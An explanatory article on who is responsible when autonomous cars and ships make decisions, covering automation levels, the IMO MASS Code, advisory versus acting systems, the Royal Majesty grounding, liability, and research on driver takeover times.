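# Responsibility for decisions made by autonomous cars and ships

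## What are autonomous cars and ships, and who decides in them?

An autonomous car or ship is a vehicle whose software does some or all of the work of a driver or bridge crew, including deciding what to do next. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in 15 American metropolitan areas, and a few crewless vessels survey the seabed off Norway and Australia while their operators work on land. When such a vehicle hurts someone, it is often unclear who should be held responsible. Road law and maritime law both developed on the assumption that a person is at the controls. In an autonomous vehicle, that person may be behind the wheel with little to do or in an office watching several ships on a screen, or there may be no such person.

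The software runs in a loop. Sensors (cameras, radar and, on many cars, lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses) collect data on the surroundings. The software uses the data to estimate where things are and how they will probably move, then selects an action, such as holding the lane, slowing down or altering course to starboard. Motors carry out the action through the brakes, steering, rudder or propellers, the sensors detect the result, and the loop starts again. A car repeats the loop many times a second. In June 2026 the *Letitia*, a 135-metre inland container vessel, used this loop to sail through the port of Rotterdam. According to The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping*, the vessel undocked, sailed among ordinary traffic, avoided other vessels where necessary and docked again, all under its own control.

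Embodied AI senses its surroundings, decides what to do, and acts on them through a physical machine. Wayve (2026), the British company whose software drives London's first robotaxis, uses the term for its own technology. An advisory system only recommends an action, which a person then carries out or refuses. For both kinds of system, "decide" means only that software selects one of several options, and does not imply understanding or intention.

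### Cars: six levels

SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the car industry, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016. The levels depend on whether the driver or the system does each of three jobs: steering and controlling speed; watching the road and responding to what happens on it; and acting as the fallback, which means taking over or bringing the car to a safe stop when the system fails or reaches its limits.

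| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Human | Human | Human | n/a |
| 1: driver assistance | System does one, human the other | Human | Human | Set conditions |
| 2: partial | System | Human | Human | Set conditions |
| 3: conditional | System | System | Human, on request | Set conditions |
| 4: high | System | System | System | Set conditions |
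| 5: full | System | System | System | Wherever a human could drive |

Some steps between levels change who decides more than others. A level 2 car may steer itself for an hour, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver throughout, because she has to watch the road and correct the car's mistakes. (Automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment, leaves a car at level 0.) At level 3 the system watches the road, and she may look away if she stays ready to take over when the system requests it. At level 4 nobody has to be ready, because a system that reaches its limits must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside, without human help. This is why a level 4 car, unlike a level 3 car, can travel empty. In J3016, the term automated driving system (ADS) applies only to levels 3 to 5.

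"Set conditions" in the table means the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions, such as place, weather and traffic, in which a system is designed to work as intended. A level means little unless its ODD is also known. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs level 4 cars, and the most visible part of their ODD is the map of where they operate. In *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, Lambert (2026) reported one week's additions to that map in October, in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area.

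A regulator can also restrict where a car may drive itself without changing its level of automation. *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), in the Bulgarian newspaper Sega, reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's level 4 driverless cars from the state's freeways in November 2026. Three of the cars had driven into a construction zone on 5 November, and a second incident, involving Highway Patrol vehicles, followed the next day. Waymo then suspended paid freeway rides in every market that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel.

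J3016 also assigns levels by what a feature is designed to do in production. A test car whose safety driver constantly watches the road still counts as level 4 if its makers are building it to drive without one. A car's level is therefore not enough to determine who is watching the road on a given trip.

### Ships: from degrees to modes

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, began with a similar scale. It spent several years reviewing how its existing treaties would apply to autonomous ships, and for this review, called a scoping exercise, it distinguished four degrees of autonomy. *IMO Adopts MASS Code* (Morgan, 2026) summarises them. At degree one, seafarers are aboard and automated systems support their decisions. At degree two, people operate the ship from another location while seafarers remain available on board. At degree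 three, people operate the ship remotely with no crew aboard. At degree four, the ship's systems determine its actions without human direction.

This scale mixes where the people are with whether people or software make the decisions. The first three degrees differ mainly in where the people are, and only the fourth is about software making decisions. A ship with a full crew aboard and software that steers it across an ocean doesn't clearly fit any of the degrees.

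In May 2026 the agency adopted safety rules for maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS), which it defines as ships that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. The rules are voluntary, apply to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026. Morgan writes that they cover all four degrees, which is a fair description of their scope, but chapter 4 of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* does not include the degrees among its definitions. The Code instead uses modes of operation, which describe whether a ship's functions are autonomous or remotely operated and whether people are on board.

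The Code applies separately to each function, such as navigation or running the machinery, even where people aboard handle the rest. For every mode, the ship's documents should state which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which "agents" perform them, which agents supervise, and whether those agents are on the ship or ashore. An agent can be a human or software. Agents perform "control actions", which include gathering information, analysing it, deciding and carrying out the decision, so software may gather the information on a ship where a person still decides. A function counts as autonomous if its equipment is designed and verified to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions.

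Three Norwegian ships show why it is useful to classify each function separately. Each sails without a chief engineer aboard, and one engineer in a centre on land oversees all three, according to *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. The project's partners hope to move the navigator ashore next, and then the captain. The ships seem to be at degree two if judged by their engine rooms, but at degree one if judged by their bridges. Under the Code, nobody has to choose between the two, because each function has its own entry.

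Modes can also change during a voyage. MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a plan for a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be empty only in specific low-risk conditions, such as open ocean. The plan is a concept study, and no ship sails under it yet.

The Code sets limits at two levels, while car engineers generally use one. Each system has its own ODD, and the ship as a whole has an operational envelope, which describes what it can and cannot do. Suppose fog blinds the cameras while the radar still gives an adequate picture. The camera system has left its ODD, but the ship can carry on within its envelope, in what the Code calls a degraded state. If the radar then fails too and the ship can no longer stay inside its envelope, it should enter a fallback state, which its designers defined and risk-assessed in advance.

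Remote operation is different from autonomy, though the two are often combined. A remote operations centre (ROC) is a place away from the ship from which some or all of its functions can be operated, and a remote operator is a qualified person employed or engaged to do so. On a purely remote-controlled ship, a human still makes the decisions, but from a distance and through a data link. That link can fail. Kongsberg Maritime's *remote control*, a shipbuilder's account of the crewless survey vessel Reach Remote 1, mentions that seagulls nesting on the satellite antennas occasionally disrupted the connection.

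Once software takes over routine navigation, the remote operator supervises ships instead of steering them, often several at a time. In the system that SINTEF and Kongsberg Maritime are developing, the screens normally show only the most critical information about each ship. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships need help at once, responsibility passes to another remote crew. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, Haagensen (2026) says that control of his own company's fleet has been "redistributed, not removed". As an executive at a firm that sells such operations, he has reason to stress the human presence, but his description fits how remote operation centres work. The Code keeps a human master responsible for the ship in every mode of operation.

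Robotaxi companies have remote staff too. J3016 distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes, from remote assistance, in which that person gives a stuck car information or advice and the automated driving system keeps driving.

### What runs today

Driverless car services are an ordinary business in parts of the United States and China. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that Waymo operated in 14 cities at the start of September. By late October the company claimed 15 metropolitan areas and more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*. Data from the California Public Utilities Commission make the claim believable. Based on these data, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported 1,528,823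 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June and were adding about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. UA.News reports in *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* that teenagers can ride without an adult from the age of 13 in eight cities, and a 13-year-old in the back seat cannot sensibly be treated as the fallback.

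Uber and Wayve opened London's first robotaxi service on 3 September 2026 with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel. Wayve's system controls the car while the safety driver monitors the journey and can intervene, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service* (2026). During a press demonstration two days before the launch, the driver briefly took over at an intersection near Big Ben. The two companies had safety authorisation for 15 supervised vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*, and could give no date for removing the drivers. Zagreb got its robotaxis earlier, also with a supervisor on board. Waymo hoped to carry passengers in London with nobody behind the wheel by the end of 2026, subject to government approval. As of late October, fully autonomous vehicles were not available on British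 roads, and Anthony Gold Solicitors doubted in *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) that the country's special liability rules for self-driving vehicles cover a taxi with a safety driver.

There are far fewer autonomous ships than autonomous cars. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as "currently limited", though successful trials are increasing. Most crewless vessels in use are small craft that survey seabeds and inspect pipelines and cables, according to MarineLink's *Autonomy Offshore*, and large cargo ships that cross oceans without a crew remain a longer-term prospect.

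Reach Remote 1, 24 metres long, is the best-documented case. It began work in April 2025 with a support vessel alongside so that people could observe it. That October, the Norwegian Maritime Authority allowed it to sail without one, and it left on its own for a gas field off Norway, as its owner, Reach Subsea, announced in *Reach Remote 1* (2025). A sister vessel has worked off Australia since December 2025, and the owner has ordered two more. Cargo ships lag behind, and the all-electric *Marit*, built to cross the Oslofjord with nobody aboard, still carried two people in 2026 while awaiting final approval.

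### Four meanings of "responsible"

Suppose a driverless taxi turns across a cycle lane at dusk and breaks a cyclist's leg. A week earlier, a technician had refitted one of the taxi's sensors. He followed the company's manual exactly, but it gave the wrong angle for the sensor.

Before anything happened, the company had to keep its cars fit for the road, the technician had to follow the procedure, and the cyclist had to show lights. Duties like these, which come with a position, are called role responsibility. Causal responsibility is wider and means having contributed to the outcome, whether or not one was at fault. The technician has causal responsibility, as do the author of the manual, the sensor, the software that selected the turn and, arguably, the fading light.

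Legal liability means being answerable in law, through punishment or compensation. A court might order the company to pay the cyclist even though nobody there was careless, because some laws impose strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove fault. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame, praise or a demand for explanation. Blaming the technician seems wrong, since he did what a conscientious person in his job would do. Blaming the manual's author would seem right if she had seen a test report that exposed the error and had not corrected it. If nobody could have known about the error, perhaps no one is to blame, and some philosophers see a responsibility gap in such cases.

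These meanings are easy to confuse, even in official texts. The MASS Code describes an agent, which may be software, as "responsible for" performing or supervising control actions, and later calls for a human master "responsible for" the ship. The first use assigns a task, which software can be given, but software cannot pay compensation, and few people would think it appropriate to blame it.

Practical ethics here is reasoning about what particular people should do before and after such an accident: the designers who build these systems, the assessors who certify them and the regulators who set the rules. Much of it concerns decisions that look technical. The Norwegian Maritime Authority had to judge how much evidence it needed before letting Reach Remote 1 sail without its escort. Someone has to decide how many ships one engineer may watch. Engineers can estimate the danger that a freeway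 taxi poses to road workers, but they cannot determine by measurement how much of that danger the workers should bear so that passengers travel faster. California's DMV had to decide that question in November, and it closed the freeways to the taxis.

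## What changes when a system acts instead of advising?

The same software can recommend a turn or make it. Splitting a decision into parts makes it easier to see how much of it a person still makes. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four stages at which a machine can take over human work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Engineers can automate each stage separately and to any degree. An ordinary ship's autopilot, for example, automates the last stage by steering a course that a person has chosen.

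The "control actions" in the MASS Code are nearly the same four stages. The IMO's definition joins them with "or", so software that only gathers information performs a control action. Equipment that determines control actions without human intervention counts as autonomous, so on a literal reading, a system could be autonomous and still leave the steering to a person. The word "autonomous" is therefore not enough to establish whether software acts or advises, and one has to check which stages the ship's documents assign to it.

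### One turn, made twice

Suppose a cargo ship is sailing north at 12 knots at night. Another ship, four miles further north and three miles to the east, is sailing west at 9 knots. Both will reach the same point in 20 minutes. Under the international collision regulations (COLREG), a ship with a crossing vessel on its starboard side must keep out of the way, so the northbound ship has to act.

If the ship has an advisory system, software uses positions from radar and radio broadcasts to predict the collision. A display on the bridge recommends a turn of 30 degrees to starboard, which would make the ships pass about 1.6 miles apart. The officer on watch reads the recommendation, then looks out of the window and sees a cluster of dim lights to starboard, probably small fishing boats that the radar has lost among the waves. She slows down instead and lets the other ship cross ahead.

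If the ship has an autonomous navigation system, the software receives the same data, predicts the same collision, selects the same turn and moves the rudder. If its cameras have missed the fishing boats, the ship turns towards them. The officer may still be able to stop it, since the Code calls for an override that is simple to operate, independent of the navigation system and immediate in effect, but she has to notice the problem first. The ship now turns unless somebody intervenes, rather than only when the officer acts, so if she does nothing, that counts as consent.

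Software on a single ship can advise on some decisions and act on others. Under the Code, navigation software may draw up a voyage plan, but it should not use the plan until the master has checked and approved it. Collision avoidance has no such approval step. The software has to assess the risk and act in time, and waiting for approval could make it act too late.

The same contrast exists in cars, but over a much shorter period. A collision warning sounds when the vehicle ahead brakes, and the driver decides whether to brake or steer around it. An automated driving system (ADS) brakes or steers by itself.

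| Stage | Bridge display or collision warning | Autonomous navigation system or ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software, plus what the person sees and hears | Software |
| Analysing it | Software, plus the person's own judgement | Software |
| Choosing an action | Person, with or without a recommendation | Software |
| Carrying it out | Person | Software |

The person appears in every row of the middle column because someone using an advisory system does more than press the button. In *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, Albrecht, Braun and colleagues distinguish a person who is in charge of a decision from the start, with software supporting her, from one who can only veto an autonomous system's decision. The officer who saw the fishing boats was in charge from the start. If she had looked only at the display, she could only have vetoed the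 system's decision, and she would have had no reason to do so.

The officer also knew things about the situation that nobody had entered into the system, and she could interpret rules that are deliberately vague. COLREG requires a ship to act in "ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship". Under the Code, decisions to alter course or speed should be "timely". An officer works out what these words require in each encounter, given the traffic and weather, but a designer has to do so in advance for every encounter the ship will ever have, and usually has to turn the answer into a number.

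After an accident, investigators can ask a ship's officer why she acted as she did, but with an autonomous ship they have to rely on recorded data. The Code calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions, and for operators to keep them for at least 30 days. These logs may be more accurate than anyone's memory, but they record what the software computed, and if it uses machine learning, it can be hard to explain why it produced that result.

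### The semantic gap

The problem of turning "ample time" into a number is an example of what *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls the semantic gap, the difference between what designers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. People's intentions are partly implicit and often ambiguous, while a specification has to be explicit. Every complex product has such a gap, but *Mind the Gaps* gives three reasons why it is wider for autonomous systems.

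Specifying how an autonomous car should behave is difficult for three reasons. First, a city street contains too many kinds of people, vehicles and behaviour to list, and it keeps changing after the car goes on sale, partly because people act differently around driverless cars. Second, the car itself is complex, and its sensors and algorithms have limits that its designers may not foresee. Third, decisions pass from the driver to software. Human drivers cross solid white lines every day to get round obstacles, without anyone having to write down when that is acceptable. A driverless car that refused to cross could surprise the driver behind and cause a rear-end collision, so somebody has to specify when its software may break the rule.

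Engineers can use machine learning to train a system on examples when they can't write rules, but Burton and colleagues think this only moves the problem. In their example, a system gives an 83 per cent probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which a human couldn't tell from the first, it gives the same object a 26 per cent probability of being a person and 67 per cent of being a road sign. The engineers no longer have to specify what a pedestrian looks like, but they have to show that the system has learned what they meant, and they can't easily tell why it classifies an object as it does.

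Advisory systems have a semantic gap too. Burton and colleagues' example is AI Clinician, software that advises intensive-care doctors on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It sorts patients into 750 states by 48 variables and recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. The designers intended it to help cure patients, but they could only specify a narrower goal, which was to choose the doses likely to move a patient from the present state to a better one. The software ignores the patient's history and uses only what is in the electronic record. Some fluid losses are never recorded, so it may recommend more fluid even when any doctor at the bedside could tell that the patient is already waterlogged.

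In that case the doctor refuses the advice and the patient is not harmed. She makes up for what the designers could not specify, and she may do it so routinely that nobody notices the gap. A level 4 car has no driver to do this, so its specification has to cover every situation, including those with no completely safe option.

Engineers mostly respond by making the system's task easier. They confine a robotaxi to streets they have mapped in detail, or a level 3 car to certain motorways in good weather with no overtaking. They check one kind of sensor against another, and they have the car pull over when a situation is ambiguous. These measures narrow the gap, but the car goes to fewer places, stops more often or costs more because it needs extra equipment. Burton and colleagues expect developers to relax the limits as evidence accumulates, which means that they will write some of the specification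 after the cars are on the road.

### Harm to people who never agreed to the risk

Li, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) write that a poor software recommendation may only be inconvenient, while a similar decision in the physical world can damage property or endanger people. They conclude in *Embodied AI in Action*, a white paper from a panel at a car engineering congress, that embodied AI needs a higher standard of assurance.

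A system's advice can kill, just as its actions can. About a fifth of the patients for whom AI Clinician is meant die within 90 days, and a wrong dose could add to that number. But a recommendation harms nobody until a person acts on it, so someone has a chance to catch the mistake first. When an automated driving system (ADS) selects a wrong turn, the car steers at once, and correcting the software later can't undo a death that results.

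A passenger who orders a driverless taxi consents to some risk in exchange for the ride, but a cyclist beside it is put at risk without consenting or getting anything in return. Ordinary drivers impose risks on cyclists too, but a crash that kills others may also kill the driver, which gives him a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on the law. Albrecht and colleagues count taking people out of danger as a benefit of autonomy, and it is one for the crew of a cargo ship, but if a crewless ship hits a fishing boat, the people on the fishing boat are the only ones at risk.

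A crewless ship may well be safer than a crewed one, since software doesn't get tired and can react faster than a human. But the remaining risk falls on outsiders who had no say in accepting it. They depend on regulators to have asked how large it is.

### When advice decides

The officer who spotted the fishing boats was alert and sceptical. Albrecht and colleagues describe two ways a person in her position can stop deciding while formally remaining in charge. In rubber stamping, she approves the software's proposals without the expertise or time to assess them. Automation bias affects people who could assess the proposals but give them too much weight, sometimes against their own better judgement. The paper is conceptual and relies on earlier research for evidence of automation bias, but a well-documented accident shows what it can look like at sea.

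On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston. About 52 minutes later the cable to its GPS antenna came loose, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates and no longer corrected for wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship west. The following evening, the ship ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was, with 1,509 people aboard. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

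The officers had several ways to discover the error. The GPS receiver's small screen showed the abbreviations for "dead reckoning" and for an invalid satellite position, and all the officers knew what these meant. An older radio positioning system, Loran-C, was apparently working throughout and gave the correct position at the place where the ship grounded. The master also required the officers to plot the ship's position on the chart every hour. They did, but took the coordinates from the faulty GPS receiver, so the plots matched the electronic map and could not reveal the error.

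They seem to have relied on an alarm to warn them of bad GPS data. The alarm compared the receiver's position with the autopilot's own dead reckoning and sounded if the two differed by more than 200 metres. Once the receiver was also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed sensor, the two estimates were practically identical, and the alarm stayed silent for the rest of the voyage.

On the last evening, the chief officer detected a buoy on the radar about where he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck. The second officer, who relieved him, did nothing when lookouts reported red lights to port. He never saw the next buoy in the lanes, but when the master asked, he said he had. He later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Minutes before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white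 water dead ahead, and the second officer again did nothing.

The autopilot was steering, so the system was doing more than advising. But the officers were still responsible for checking the position, and they had more than a day and a second instrument to do it with, as well as full authority to change course. The NTSB attributed their failure partly to how automation had changed the job. A watch officer who used to gather information and steer by it now monitored equipment passively, which people are bad at. The GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, and the map display was very convincing. The manufacturer's manual warned that operators with little to do might fail to monitor the system. This fits what Parasuraman and colleagues observed, that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

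The NTSB's probable cause included overreliance on automation, poor training, deficiencies in the design of the bridge system and the second officer's failure to act on what he saw. But *On Your Watch*, an article on bridge automation, objects to the NTSB's description of the accident as a "single-point catastrophic failure". It argues that no single fault would have been enough, and that the label hides how the gap between the ship's real and supposed positions grew for hours. The objection seems right. The error would not have occurred without the loose cable, but checking the position against Loran-C at any time on the last day would probably have exposed it.

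The case also shows the value of having someone to question. Investigators used data from one of the ship's logs to time the loss of GPS almost to the second, but they could not have learned from any log why an officer reported a buoy he hadn't seen. They learned that from his testimony at a hearing within a week of the accident. Later they wanted to know whether he was also the unidentified person who had interrupted a radio conversation in which fishing boats were discussing a cruise ship in the wrong place. By then the cruise line had released him and he had left the country, and they never found out.

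A diagram of who does what at each stage would not have shown any of this. It would have classed the officers of the *Royal Majesty* as analysing information, when in practice they were copying numbers from a screen onto a chart. In an exchange about models of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with fellow researcher Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

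Doctors who use AI advice are under a similar pressure. Burton and colleagues describe a dilemma in which the doctor either forms her own opinion of the right treatment, which makes the software less useful, or accepts the recommendation blindly, in which case it is no longer advice. A busy doctor may drift towards blind acceptance, though officially she still makes the decision.

A doctor who uses software can become a "liability sink", a person who absorbs the liability for a fault that lies elsewhere, as a heat sink absorbs heat from a computer chip. Burton and colleagues' account of English law helps explain why. A hospital is liable when a doctor it employs is negligent, but software is not a legal person and can't be negligent, so the hospital isn't liable for its errors in the same way. A patient who sues the manufacturer has to prove a defect or a fault, which is difficult when the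 software is opaque and may have changed since it was sold. The doctor's conduct is much easier to judge by ordinary standards of negligence. A claim is therefore likely to be based on her negligence, even if the hospital ends up paying.

Whether this is unfair to her depends on what she could have done. If she had time to examine the patient and didn't bother, she deserves some of the blame. If the hospital expected her to approve recommendations faster than she could check them, it made her responsible for decisions she had no real chance to make. Both cases have the same legal form, because the software only advised her and she made the final decision.

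### How far the difference is one of degree

A person has the final say in practice only if she has time to think, information that doesn't come from the machine she is checking, and the authority to refuse or reverse what it does. The MASS Code contains similar provisions. Crew and remote operators should have "ample time" and "sufficient information" to take control, and the master should have the means to intervene, though the Code doesn't specify how much time is "ample".

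Some systems that act leave people more control than some that only advise. For example, an autonomous ship might begin a turn 20 minutes before a possible collision. It doesn't need permission from the master ashore, but she can watch the turn through her own camera view and has a working override. A driver whose collision warning sounds one second before impact has far less control, even though the warning is purely advisory, because there is almost no chance to do anything except brake, if that.

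A person checking a system needs time, authority and independent information, and having plenty of one doesn't make up for lacking another. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had plenty of time and authority, but all the information they used came from the instrument they were supposed to be checking. A doctor with full access to the patient and the right to reject a recommendation can't use either if the next recommendation is already waiting and there is no time.

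The difference between advising and acting is largely one of degree, but at the extreme nobody can intervene. When an empty driverless taxi turns across a cycle lane, nobody has the time, information or authority to stop it, and a better display would not help because nobody is there to look at it. People made the important decisions earlier, when they specified the software, tested it and allowed it on the road. The problem of the responsibility gap is whether those decisions are enough to make any of them blameworthy for the turn.

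Requiring a person's approval doesn't necessarily return a system to an advisory role. Albrecht and colleagues argue that the system must either wait for the person, losing the speed that was one reason for building it, or keep its speed and make the approval a formality. A ship with 20 minutes to spare can often wait, but a car usually can't.

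## How much time does a human have to intervene?

A person can prevent a machine's mistake only if she has time to. She has the time until the harm would occur, minus the time the machine needs to stop or turn after she gives the order. In what remains, she has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, choose a response and carry it out.

If a vehicle is heading straight at a stationary obstacle, a human has d/v − v/2a to start braking hard enough to avoid a collision, where d is the distance to the obstacle, v the vehicle's speed and a its deceleration under hard braking. The first term is the time to impact if nobody brakes. The second is the time the vehicle would take to cover its stopping distance, v²/2a, at its original speed.

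Suppose a car on a motorway is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) when a stopped vehicle comes into view 90 metres ahead. Without braking, the car would hit it in three seconds. Braking hard on a dry road, at 7 m/s², takes about 64 metres. A human would therefore have to start braking within the first 26 metres, which the car covers in under 0.9 seconds. The actual time is even shorter because brakes don't reach full force instantly. At 20 m/s, the human would have just over three seconds, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

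At sea, an officer can have plenty of time to intervene, but only if a person or sensor detects the danger early. If two ships approach each other head-on at 15 knots each, the gap closes at 30 knots, and at six nautical miles they are 12 minutes from a collision. If nobody notices the danger until they are one nautical mile apart, two minutes remain. Ships also turn slowly. If a ship needed 90 seconds to get clear after the helm order (an illustrative figure, since it varies with size, load and speed), the officer would have ten and a half minutes to give that order in the first case and 30 seconds in the second.

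### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have mainly used simulators to measure how long drivers take to regain control. Typically, the car drives itself while the participant reads, watches a video or does nothing. The system then issues a takeover request by sound, light or vibration, for example because two crashed cars block the lane, and the researchers time how long the participant takes to brake or steer.

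*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used a real car. The 520 mean takeover times averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the most urgent scenarios, where a collision was usually eight seconds away or less, the average fell to 2.25 seconds. In the motorway example, a driver who took 2.25 seconds would cover three-quarters of the 90 metres before braking and would hit the obstacle at about 87 km/h.

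Some experiments changed one condition and held the rest constant, which allows conclusions about causes. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences:

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Hands-free visual task | +0.29 s |
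| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of visual only (few studies) | −1.41 s |

The first row shows why the overall average is hard to interpret. Drivers took over more slowly when they had more time. When Politis and colleagues gave drivers a 60-second countdown, they took nearly 20 seconds, though they could surely have acted sooner. Zhang and colleagues want future research to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

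The practice effect is a reason for caution in applying these results to real roads. An owner whose car has issued no takeover request for three months is more like a participant facing her first takeover than her second. The participant also knows she is about to be tested, whereas the owner has no such warning.

Averages also hide how long the slowest drivers take. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) warns that individuals may have taken much longer than the means suggest, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, includes a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If individual times follow a log-normal curve,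 with the long right tail that researchers usually find, a rough calculation suggests that about one such driver in 12 would need more than seven seconds and about one in 80 more than ten. The scenario was not urgent, so some of them were probably taking their time. But a designer who allowed exactly 4.33 seconds would give about four in ten of them too little time.

### From touching the wheel to understanding the road

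Researchers disagree about when a takeover ends. An international standard measures it up to the start of manual driving. Some researchers take this to mean when the driver's hands are back on the wheel, and others the first deliberate steering or braking. Putting hands back on the wheel is largely a reflex. Zeeb and colleagues noticed in 2016 that it takes about the same time in different situations, so that time is a poor measure of whether the driver has understood what is happening. Liang and colleagues therefore measure up to the first conscious input, which researchers usually identify by a steering movement of more than two degrees or by the brake pedal passing 10 per cent of its travel.

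Drivers may deliberately steer or brake before they understand the situation. When Gold and colleagues gave drivers seven seconds to intervene in a 2013 study, the drivers acted after 2.89 seconds on average but showed low situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what was around them. A driver who swerves after three seconds may not know whether there is a motorcycle in the next lane. Checking takes time, and in an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. *Driver situation awareness for regaining control*, a review of 34 empirical studies, lists 23 factors that influence this awareness, so a single figure is unlikely to describe how long drivers need to regain it.

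*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) covers the timing and quality of takeovers in 51 experiments. Drivers took over less well if they had been doing something else, particularly a task that made the same demands as driving, such as reading, which also requires the eyes. Giving them extra information during the takeover had no measurable effect. The evidence that having less time to take over impaired performance was surprisingly weak.

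One possible explanation is that researchers don't agree on what a good takeover is. Liang and colleagues found 38 different indicators in the literature, and people can read the same indicator in opposite ways. Gold and colleagues treated it as a good sign if the time left before a collision never got short, but Radlmayr and colleagues objected that drivers often achieve this by braking abruptly. The tasks in the experiments may also be too simple. In a simulator study of 32 people, *Task-specific versus free-choice non-driving-related tasks*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that varied tasks and frequent switching between them significantly affected takeovers. An experiment with one set task can't capture this effect.

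Experimenters who recommend a time budget mostly choose between 5 and 15 seconds, and seven seconds is common in tests. The budget is the time the car would take to reach the obstacle at its current speed, without subtracting braking time. At 30 m/s, subtracting braking time would leave the driver 4.9 of the seven seconds. Averaging such recommendations, Liang and colleagues put the takeover itself at 2.65 seconds and the buffer after it at 6 seconds. More than two-thirds of the recommended time therefore comes after the driver's first input, while she steadies the car, checks the traffic and completes the manoeuvre.

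A longer time budget isn't always better. Huang and Pitts warn that drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it. Wan and Wu tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable, although elderly drivers in a study by Yin and Pan preferred 45 seconds to 15. Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which extra time first improves the outcome and then worsens it, but they describe the pattern only qualitatively and give no measured peak. They would like cars to set the budget for each driver, which would require predicting, before trouble arises, how slowly that driver will respond. They describe the use of cameras to track drivers' attention for this purpose as still emerging.

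### The transition demand in UN Regulation 157

Researchers had not agreed on how much time a human needs to intervene when regulators had to set a figure. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval requirements for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. It entered into force in January 2021, and the UN treaty record lists 57 parties. The original version capped the speed at 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

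When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to resume driving. Some demands are planned, such as one before a motorway exit. Others follow events that are likely to happen at some point but aren't known in advance, such as road works, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a lorry. If the driver is watching a film on the car's own screen, the film stops. If she doesn't respond during the transition phase, the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop.

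The figure usually given for this phase is ten seconds, meaning that the system waits at least that long after the demand starts before it begins the manoeuvre, unless a severe failure forces it to act earlier. Manufacturers have to check this figure against the version of Regulation 157 in force, because the rules keep changing. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, sent a further supplement to the regulation to a vote in June 2026.

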